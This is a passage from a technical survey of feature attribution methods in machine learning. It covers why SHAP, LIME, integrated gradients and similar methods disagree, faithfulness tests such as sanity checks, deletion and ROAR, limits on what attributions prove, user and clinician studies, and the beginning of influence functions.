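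Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of COMPAS's seven features, and two random rankings would share 71% of those on average, so a fairly high feature agreement on COMPAS means little. On the news texts, they compared the top 11 of 44 words. Random rankings would share 25% of those on average and place only about 2% in the same position, so the methods agreed more than random rankings would, even where their agreement was low.

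Sarpong and Commey summarise the study with a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the results range from 0.001 to 0.90, so the median is a poor guide to how closely any particular pair of methods agrees.

### How practitioners choose

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. For each pair of methods, the team had picked the defendant on whom the two rankings correlated most, so typical cases would probably show more disagreement.

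Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7.0% of those that involved it. A third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another 32% were about which explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model.

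Relying on intuition to choose between explanations is especially risky when the goal is to find faults. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and suspected that the data was biased. Someone who chose the more sensible-looking explanation would have missed this sign of possible bias.

The paper reports that 12 of 14 people (86%) described using arbitrary rules of thumb or having no way to resolve disagreements at work. Only interviewees who had met the problem in their work were asked this question. The interviewees came from their companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so they may also use several methods more often than most data scientists. The study is good evidence that specialists lacked a shared procedure, but weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

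### What averaging can and can't repair

One response to the disagreement is to combine the explanations. Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* proposes a method called AGREE, which gives more weight to more robust explanations.

Averaging reduces random errors, such as the differences between LIME runs with different masks, but it can't reconcile methods that measure different things. The average of the five rows for the bicycle is (0.8, 0.4), which is neither the effect of removing a part nor the effect of adding one, and sums to 1.2 when only one bicycle was produced. Leaving out the gradient changes the average to (0.75, 0.5), so the result depends on how many methods of each kind the analyst includes.

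Averaging the methods' scores preserves any errors they share. With a black baseline, occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients all give a black pixel a score of zero, so their average is also zero, even if that pixel matters to the prediction. Weighting the methods by robustness doesn't solve this, because a method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly robust but useless. Averaging is safest for repeated runs of one method with the same settings.

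### Training models whose explanations agree

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) instead change the model, by adding a penalty during training when the plain gradient and integrated gradients give poorly correlated scores or rankings. A setting, λ, controls the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

They tested this on three tabular datasets with six or seven columns each. On a housing dataset, the pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in the penalty, rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The models still beat linear ones on all three datasets.

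Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the penalty had worked by making the explanations meaningless. They added columns of random numbers, which a good explanation should ignore. On the electricity data, LIME put a random column in its top five for 11.8% of predictions from the ordinary model and 9.1% from the model trained for agreement. The explanations didn't get worse by this test, but the test doesn't measure whether they rank the real columns correctly.

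The trained models also became more linear, as the function-fitting account predicts. But linearity can't be the whole explanation. Schwarzschild and colleagues used weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, to make other networks about as linear, and agreement hardly improved.

This approach can't explain a model already in use, because it replaces that model with another. It may also discourage the model from learning real interactions, such as needing both parts to recognize a bicycle. A slight loss of accuracy may be acceptable for a new model on a small table, but the methods already agreed strongly on boosted trees for many tables without the extra training.

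### Reporting assumptions and using the differences

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that authors often leave unstated: the value function, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Their survey offers a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, which would let a reader see whether two methods measure the same thing, though it wouldn't make them agree.

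Even a full description of the method may not be enough to interpret its output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative? (2025)* argues that for complex models, a single explanation provides no tangible information about the decision function unless we also know that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. In the bicycle example, the gradient of (1, 0) is much more useful if we also know that it holds as long as there are fewer frames than pairs of wheels.

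Once the target and baseline are the same, the remaining differences can reveal how the model combines its features. On a linear model, occlusion, SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly, so a gap between them is a sign of nonlinearity. With two features and one baseline, a little algebra gives

occlusion score − SHAP value = ½ × interaction.

The difference between the two methods' scores is 1 − ½ = ½ for the bicycle and 0 − ½ = −½ for the review with "awful" and "terrible". In each case, this is half the interaction, which is +1 for the bicycle and −1 for the review. Averaging the two methods' scores would hide this difference.

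SHAP and integrated gradients distribute the same total, so a gap between them points to what the function does between off and on, such as the effect of surplus wheels.

With more than two features, the gap between a feature's occlusion and SHAP scores combines all the interactions that involve that feature. Occlusion counts each interaction in full, while SHAP divides it equally among the features involved. Positive and negative interactions can cancel, so a feature with a gap of zero may still interact with others. A large gap is a reason to compute the feature's interactions directly.

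## Does an attribution reflect what the model computes?

Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, but an attribution can also be wrong about the model. Researchers call an attribution *faithful* if it reflects what the model computes, whether or not it looks plausible. Faithfulness is hard to test because there is usually no correct attribution to compare with. If an attribution map for a photograph of a boat highlights the water, the model may rely on the water, or the method may have failed. If the map then scores low on a faithfulness test, the test itself may also be flawed.

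### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map of a trained network should differ from a map of a network that has learned nothing. They first replaced the trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. They then shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new pictures, so if its map matches the original network's, the map can't show what connects a picture with its label.

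"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied both tests to several image classifiers. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals when computing the gradient, hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM. Both methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

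After researchers randomized several layers of the model, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately with signed scores, but not with absolute values. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are random. A map that shows only absolute values therefore leaves out the signs, which depend more on the model.

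Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. A correct method would then give similar maps for both networks.

They built tasks that separate the two cases. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object and gave a different map for a random network.

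The evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the model. The method still fails on ordinary photographs, where its map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test, but on 1,000 ImageNet pictures they were much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients at finding the patches whose blurring lowered the output most. Several of these researchers helped to develop LRP, so they have an interest in the result, but they also give two reasons for the gap between the two tests that don't depend on this comparison.

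One problem with this test is that noise scores well. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between maps, depends on whether their pixels vary together. The pixels in two maps of random noise don't, so SSIM rates the maps as dissimilar, and a method that returned noise for every model would get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps their scores.

The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore a lake in the background, no later layer can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Random weights also tend to preserve strong signals. For example, one group of units may have activations ten times as large as those of a weaker group with the same number of units. Binder and colleagues derive a formula which implies that, when the stronger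 group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, so a faithful map should hardly change. They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the model at all, but not which of two passing methods is better.

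### Hiding the features with the highest scores

Deletion and insertion tests leave the model alone and change the input. The deletion test hides the features in order, starting with the highest score, and averages the model's output over the steps:

deletion score = (1/L) · Σ f(x with the k highest-scoring features hidden), for k = 1, …, L.

In the deletion test, a good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a low score is better. The insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features in the same order, so a high score is better. One example is the model f = 0.4·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.2·x3 + 0.1·x4, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0.

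| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.75 |
| x4, x3, x2, x1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 | 0.50 |

The deletion test depends only on the order of the features, not the sizes of their scores. It can't settle the disagreement about the bicycle, because hiding either part first stops production and every ranking gets a deletion score of 0.

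A more serious problem is that hiding pixels creates inputs unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar. A ranking of pixels can do well in a deletion test because removing them creates unfamiliar pictures, even if it doesn't identify what the network uses on normal ones.

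Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by hiding at most 15% of the pixels. They also cite Tomsett and others, who found that the results depend heavily on details such as whether the hidden pixels are replaced with zeros or random noise.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with inputs unlike those a network was trained on. They compute an attribution for every training and test picture, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures. If the method has found the informative pixels, the new networks should be inaccurate. They trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed, on three image datasets. The table gives the average accuracy on ImageNet after they removed the top 90% of pixels.

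| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad didn't consistently beat one. The two methods at the bottom, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, also use noisy copies of the input, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients and VarGrad takes their variance. Both tended to remove whole objects, while the basic methods removed scattered pixels. A network can do without scattered pixels because pixels in a photograph resemble their neighbours.

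ROAR tests new networks, which may use different features from the original one, so the table doesn't prove that integrated gradients are worse than guessing. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their own benchmark because, in their view, it measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which pixels a particular model uses.

Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with a simulation that also illustrates the objection. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label, and they ranked the other 12 as most important, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

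However, all 16 features in this dataset share a large noise term. The best linear model uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model depended on those 12 features, so its loss of accuracy was real. The retrained models could cancel the noise using only the remaining features. The ranking misjudged which features were informative, but it was much less wrong about which features the model used.

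The mask itself can also leak information. If a perfect method selects exactly the pixels of a boat, removing them leaves a grey silhouette that a retrained network can learn to recognise, so accuracy stays high and the method looks bad. If a test keeps the top features instead of removing them, the leak can make a bad method look good. For example, a method could always select the top left corner for a cat and the bottom right for a dog, and a retrained network could predict the label from the position alone.

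Jethani and colleagues instead train a single evaluation network on inputs with random parts hidden. Random masks contain no information about the label, so the network doesn't learn to predict the label from the masks. This also avoids retraining a network for every attribution method, but the evaluation network is still not the one the attribution explains.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own, more detailed method, but blurring the detailed maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and *ROAD*, a related test. Blurring can't add information about the model, so an improvement from blurring alone counts against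 the test.

### When the explanation gives away the label

Tests that keep only the top features have another weakness, which Jethani and colleagues call *label leakage*. LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients explain one chosen class, so keeping only their highest-scoring features removes the evidence against that class.

Suppose a classifier's logit for class 1 is 2·x1 − 2·x2, and both features equal 1, so each class has a probability of 50%. An explanation of class 1 ranks x1 first, and keeping only x1 raises the probability of class 1 to 88%. Likewise, an explanation of class 0 ranks x2 first, and keeping only x2 raises the probability of class 0 to 88%. If the tester always explains the true label, one feature therefore appears to predict it better than both features together, but the extra accuracy comes from the tester's choice of label.

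Explaining the predicted class instead prevents the true label from leaking, but the top features can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. Jethani and colleagues recommend methods that find features that preserve the probabilities of all the classes, and they prove that the best possible ranking in their own test is of this kind. Their argument is good when a reader will see only the highlighted features, as with the note that "denies chest pain", but less relevant when the reader wants to know what supported one class and will also see the negative scores.

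### Tasks with a known answer

Another approach is to build a task in which the researcher knows what the model must use. LIME's inventors did this with the classifiers limited to ten words. Gevaert and colleagues describe another example, in which Yang and Kim pasted objects into background scenes and trained networks to name either the object or the scene. The researcher knows what the network uses only if it can't succeed in some other way, and a method that passes may still fail on natural data.

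Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used planted watermarks to test how well attributions reveal shortcuts, which is a common use for them. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

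The table shows how well the networks told cats from dogs. The measure is the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

| Training pictures | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermarks on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
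| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks relied on the watermark. An attribution method that helps find shortcuts should therefore give the watermark clearly more importance in these networks than in the second group.

Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients, expected gradients, two versions of LRP and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. For each test picture, with and without the watermark, they measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector also highlighted the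 watermark.

Part of the effect comes from storing bright pixels as high numbers. When the researchers reversed this so that dark pixels had the high numbers, the networks performed about as well as before. But expected gradients and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent.

These results don't prove that every high score was wrong. A network trained on images with useless watermarks may still have to process them, perhaps to recognise the fur underneath, just as the linear model used uninformative features to cancel noise. The researchers didn't test Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME. They also took absolute values, which discards the signs of the scores, and those signs had changed under randomisation in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

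Even so, the difference of 2% to 3% is a serious problem for anyone who uses such maps to look for shortcuts. In a 2019 case, LRP was applied to a classifier of horses and cars and highlighted a photographer's watermark that turned out to be more common in one class. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not used it as a shortcut. Testing the network on pictures where the clue no longer works, as they did, gives more direct evidence of a shortcut.

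### How far do the tests agree?

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) compared 17 attribution methods on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points in space that describe a shape). It used 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness. The faithfulness metrics often ranked the methods differently. On images, integrated gradients ranked 5th of 17 on the insertion metric and 14th on the deletion metric. A version of LRP for attention layers ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and last on another.

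The researchers also checked how often the metrics' rankings of a method were significantly more consistent than random rankings. This was true in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input and DeepLIFT. The rankings were much more consistent for expected gradients, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP, but on images the metrics mostly ranked KernelSHAP low.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because the metrics measure different things. In the bicycle example, removing one part lowers the output by 1. Occlusion's scores of (1, 1) predict this correctly, while SHAP's scores of (½, ½) predict a drop of ½. Removing both parts also lowers the output by 1, which matches the sum of SHAP's scores, while occlusion's scores add up to 2. A metric that removes features one at a time will favour occlusion, and one that removes large groups may favour SHAP.

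Expected gradients did well overall on faithfulness and robustness (stability under small changes), and Klein and colleagues suggest it as a starting point. The rankings were fairly similar across datasets and networks of the same kind, but not across types of data. LIME was among the least faithful methods for images and among the most faithful for point clouds, but its robustness was poor on every type of data. The best method in a ranking can still be unsuitable for a particular job. For example, Clark and colleagues found that expected gradients highlighted watermarks whether or not they were useful.

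The benchmark also casts doubt on ROAR's most striking result, that VarGrad did far better than the basic methods and a random ranking. Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad. The two studies used different metrics, and a bias in ROAR toward large, smooth regions could explain the difference.

Klein and colleagues covered only vision, so their ranking is weak evidence about language models. The tests of ContextCite and SPEX on language models also measure the effect of removing parts of the input. A prompt with a missing sentence is usually still ordinary text, so strange inputs are probably less of a problem than with greyed-out photographs, although removing half of the words is a more drastic change.

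### Which tests can exclude a method, and which can rank methods?

| Test | Can it exclude a method? | Can it rank methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Yes, for the kind of model and task tested | No, because noise scores well |
| Deletion and insertion | Only for finding features whose removal changes the output, if it does no better than a random order | Yes, for one model and one way of hiding features |
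| ROAR | No, because the retrained model may use other features | Only roughly, for finding information in the data |
| Known answer | Yes, for the kind of feature planted | Yes, on the planted task |

A randomisation test takes the least work to run, and failing it is a reason to reject a method, provided that the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions and the correct map should change. For the remaining methods, the most relevant comparison is a known-answer test that resembles the intended use. For example, someone who wants to find watermarks in X-rays could train one model on data where a planted watermark predicts the label and another on data where it doesn't, then check whether the method distinguishes the two models. For deletion tests, it makes sense to repeat the comparison with a second way of hiding features and to include a random ranking and an edge detector as controls.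 If the order of the methods changes with the way features are hidden, the test hasn't established which method is more faithful.

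## What can a person safely conclude from an attribution?

Suppose a bank refuses a loan, and an attribution gives the applicant's six credit accounts a score of +30 points. A reader might conclude that the model uses the number of accounts, that opening another account would help, that people with more accounts are safer borrowers, or that the model relies on a shortcut.

Only the first conclusion follows from the score itself. Exact integrated gradients and marginal SHAP satisfy the dummy axiom, which means they give a score of 0 to any feature that never affects the output. A nonzero score from either method therefore proves that the model responds to the feature for some inputs. Those inputs may be far from this applicant's, or may combine values that no real applicant has. A nonzero conditional SHAP score doesn't prove that the model responds to the feature at all, because conditional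 SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores.

### The same score, opposite advice

Suppose the bank's model (A in the table) gives 10 points for each account up to four and takes away 5 for each one after that, so f(x) = 10x − 15·max(0, x − 4). The bank lends to anyone with at least 35 points. The applicant has six accounts and scores 30, so with a baseline of no accounts, completeness makes the attribution 30 − 0 = +30. But a seventh account would lower the score to 25, while closing one would raise it to 35 and secure the loan.

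| Model | 0 accounts | 5 accounts | 6 accounts | 7 accounts | Attribution at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 35 | 30 | 25 | +30 |
| B | 0 | 25 | 30 | 35 | +30 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 30 | 25 | −20 |

The applicant should get opposite advice under models A and B, even though the attribution is the same. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant, but their attributions have opposite signs. An attribution of zero also doesn't mean that changing the feature would have no effect. Under model A, someone with 12 accounts gets 0 points, the same as the baseline, so the attribution for accounts is 0 even though closing one would add 5 points.

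*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such cases exist for every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The example would therefore still hold if the bank added points for income.

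The proof needs two more assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the range the question covers, here five to seven accounts. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

The theorem concerns a person who sees only the attribution and has to say whether the output rises or falls near the input. Suppose this person answers "falling" 70% of the time when the score is +30. They are then right 70% of the time for model A, whose output falls, and 30% of the time for model B, whose output rises. These rates add up to 100%, the same total as guessing without looking at the attribution. According to the theorem, no rule can beat this total if it has to work for every model in the class. The same limit applies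 to judging whether the output changes at all.

The theorem limits what a reader can infer from SHAP and integrated gradients scores. Both methods satisfy the two axioms, so the theorem doesn't show that the axioms conflict.

It is also a worst-case result. A reader who knows that the bank's model never takes points away for extra accounts can rule out model A. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore study averages too, using models such as a·x² − x, where a is a random number from a standard bell curve. They calculate that the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of these models. The figure depends heavily on the baseline. The signs disagree in 31% of the models if half the baseline values are −0.8 and half are 0.8, but in only 2% if all of them are 0.8, close to the input.

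The experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always little better than chance at predicting whether the output was sensitive to the feature and in which direction it would change. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to chance, but the features there were single pixels, and people usually read a heat map by region.

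### Asking the model directly

The bank can answer the applicant's question by running its model with five accounts and with seven. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this approach works in general once the question is precise, such as whether changing a feature by up to 5% ever moves the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the feature does, their formula implies that five random queries will detect such a change with 92% probability. The test never raises a false alarm, because a model that ignores the feature gives the same output every time.

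The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate above 90%.

The gradient takes less computation and works for small changes. It is −5 for model A and +5 for model B, so it gives the right advice about closing one account. But it would badly mislead an applicant who closed all six, because a slope of −5 predicts a rise to 60 points and model A would give 0. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a proof by Fokkema and others that attribution methods whose scores vary continuously can fail to give correct advice near a model's decision boundary.

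A useful reply to the refused applicant would therefore name a change that the bank has tested, such as "with five accounts and everything else the same, the model would have approved the loan". An attribution might help the bank decide which changes to test first. Even after making a tested change, the applicant may still be refused, because closing an account may alter other columns, such as the length of the applicant's credit history, and the bank may have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

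### From the model to the world

Closing an account to gain 5 points doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. Queries and attributions both describe the program, and different causes behind the data can produce the same program.

Suppose people with more savings repay loans more often. Savings might cause repayment by covering bad months, or a steady job might cause both while savings have no effect on repayment. If both cases produce the same data, training produces the same model, with the same attributions and the same answer to every query. But giving people savings would improve repayment only in the first case. A researcher needs an experiment or outside knowledge of how the data arose to tell the two cases apart. Sarpong and Commey note that authors rarely state the necessary assumptions and that real data satisfy them even more rarely.

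*Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of models for colorectal cancer, warns against treating plausible attribution maps or feature rankings as biological validation, causal evidence or proof that a model is clinically useful.

### Can people find a shortcut?

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

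This is a large change, but the study had no control group that simply looked at the pictures twice. Nearly half of the students had already suspected from the two mistakes that the snow affected the predictions.

Their experiment with the two newsgroup classifiers is closer to a real decision. The researchers asked crowd workers, 100 for each way of producing the explanations, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers saw at most six words for each of six messages. They were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages, even though the other one had higher test accuracy. The workers did much better when the messages covered many of the important words than when the researchers picked messages at random.

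In another experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, its accuracy on the web pages improved, although no worker had seen those pages. Attributions helped here because the features were readable words, which the workers could judge without knowing machine learning.

A shortcut is harder to find when nobody suspects it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They classed a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of predictions to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

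The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled a map of the tag alone, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Bone age, model relies on tag | Bone age, normal model | Dog breeds, model relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
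| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On dog breeds, the gradient maps resembled the tag more closely for the normal model than for the model that relied on the tag. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned a random half about possible shortcuts. For the faulty model, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning, so the maps raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the model. The median was 2 only among people who had the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept named by the user affects a class.

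*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal an unknown shortcut. Its evidence comes from comparing models that have a shortcut with models that don't, which someone with only one suspect model can't do.

When a user already suspects a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attributions on images that contain it, for the class it goes with. A bright patch is still weak evidence, because their tests also produced false alarms. Adding the tag and counting how many predictions switch, as they did to classify their own models, is a more direct check.

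### Do maps help people predict the model?

People who understand a model should be able to predict its decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 participants, using artificial time series so that nobody could rely on everyday knowledge. They simulated an AI whose heat maps overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the series that determined its decision. Each participant saw heat maps at one of these levels, practised on 20 examples with feedback, and then predicted 20 decisions without feedback.

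Participants predicted less accurately with maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small gains on a faithfulness metric may therefore make no difference to users. Even with fully correct maps, only some participants did well above chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show how much maps help.

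Earlier studies used real attribution methods on images. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, Colin and others found no clear link between a map's faithfulness score and how well people predicted the model's output, and Nguyen and others found no link between that score and how well people and the AI classified images together. The methods in such studies also differ in how their maps look, and people can often recognise the object without a map.

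An explanation also can't improve a decision if people already have the information it contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates in advance the most an explanation could help. Most of the explanations it examined could add almost nothing to people's unaided ability to judge whether a review is positive.

### What happens when doctors see the maps?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies with 861 clinicians in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). Thirty-three of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. Attribution maps were the most common explanation. The table shows the studies most directly relevant to how maps affect decisions.

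| Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | 25 brain scans | Accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and SmoothGrad maps |
| 45 emergency physicians | Chest X-rays during routine work | No change in diagnoses after seeing AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps |
| 28 clinicians | Breast cancer | Lower accuracy as explanations became more detailed |
| 92 radiologists | 2,760 decisions | Heat maps didn't reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions |

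The neurosurgeons gained 0.8 percentage points from the maps, which was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect. The radiologists' maps were drawn by hand, so that study tests how people respond to heat maps, not the quality of any attribution method.

Of the 34 studies that measured effects on diagnosis, 23 reported a benefit. But Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon study among the 23, although nearly all of the neurosurgeons' improvement came from the AI's prediction. A study that compares unaided doctors with doctors who get both a prediction and a map can't separate the effects of the two. One Grad-CAM trial with real patients at three centres did report a significant improvement in diagnosis, so the evidence doesn't rule out a benefit in some settings.

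Doctors' opinions are a poor substitute for these measurements. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, but more trust is good only if the AI is right. A study of 27 ophthalmologists found that they often overestimated how well they understood the AI's outputs. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better.

The largest study in the review randomly assigned 118 people to LIME, LRP or counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to decide differently. The counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This suggests that people may find it easier to use an explanation of what would change the prediction than a map of scores, though the participants weren't medical experts.

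## How is the influence of a training example measured?

Influence methods score training examples instead of parts of the input. When a saliency map correctly highlights a watermark, a developer can use these methods to look for the training pictures that led the model to use it, which the map doesn't identify. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start by asking how the prediction would change if the training data had not contained a given example.

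The direct way to measure a training example's influence on a prediction is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the predictions before and after. The change is called the *leave-one-out effect*. For example, fitting the model y = w·x, a straight line through the origin, by least squares to the training points (1, 1) and (1, 3) gives a slope w of 2, so the model predicts 6 at x = 3.

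| Training data | Slope | Prediction at x = 3 | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both points | 2 | 6 | |
| Without (1, 1) | 3 | 9 | +3 |
| Without (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | −3 |

Retraining the model without each example in turn takes as many training runs as there are examples, which is infeasible for a large network. Most of the research is therefore about estimating an example's effect without retraining.

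### The influence function

Koh and Liang change an example's weight slightly instead of deleting it. Training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss J(θ) over n examples. Giving an example z extra weight ε changes the objective to J(θ) + ε·L(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Each example already has a weight of 1/n, so setting ε = −1/n removes z.

At the minimum, the gradient of the objective with respect to the parameters is zero:

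∇J(θ) + ε·∇L(z, θ) = 0.

When ε changes, θ has to move to keep this equation true. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, or

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ).

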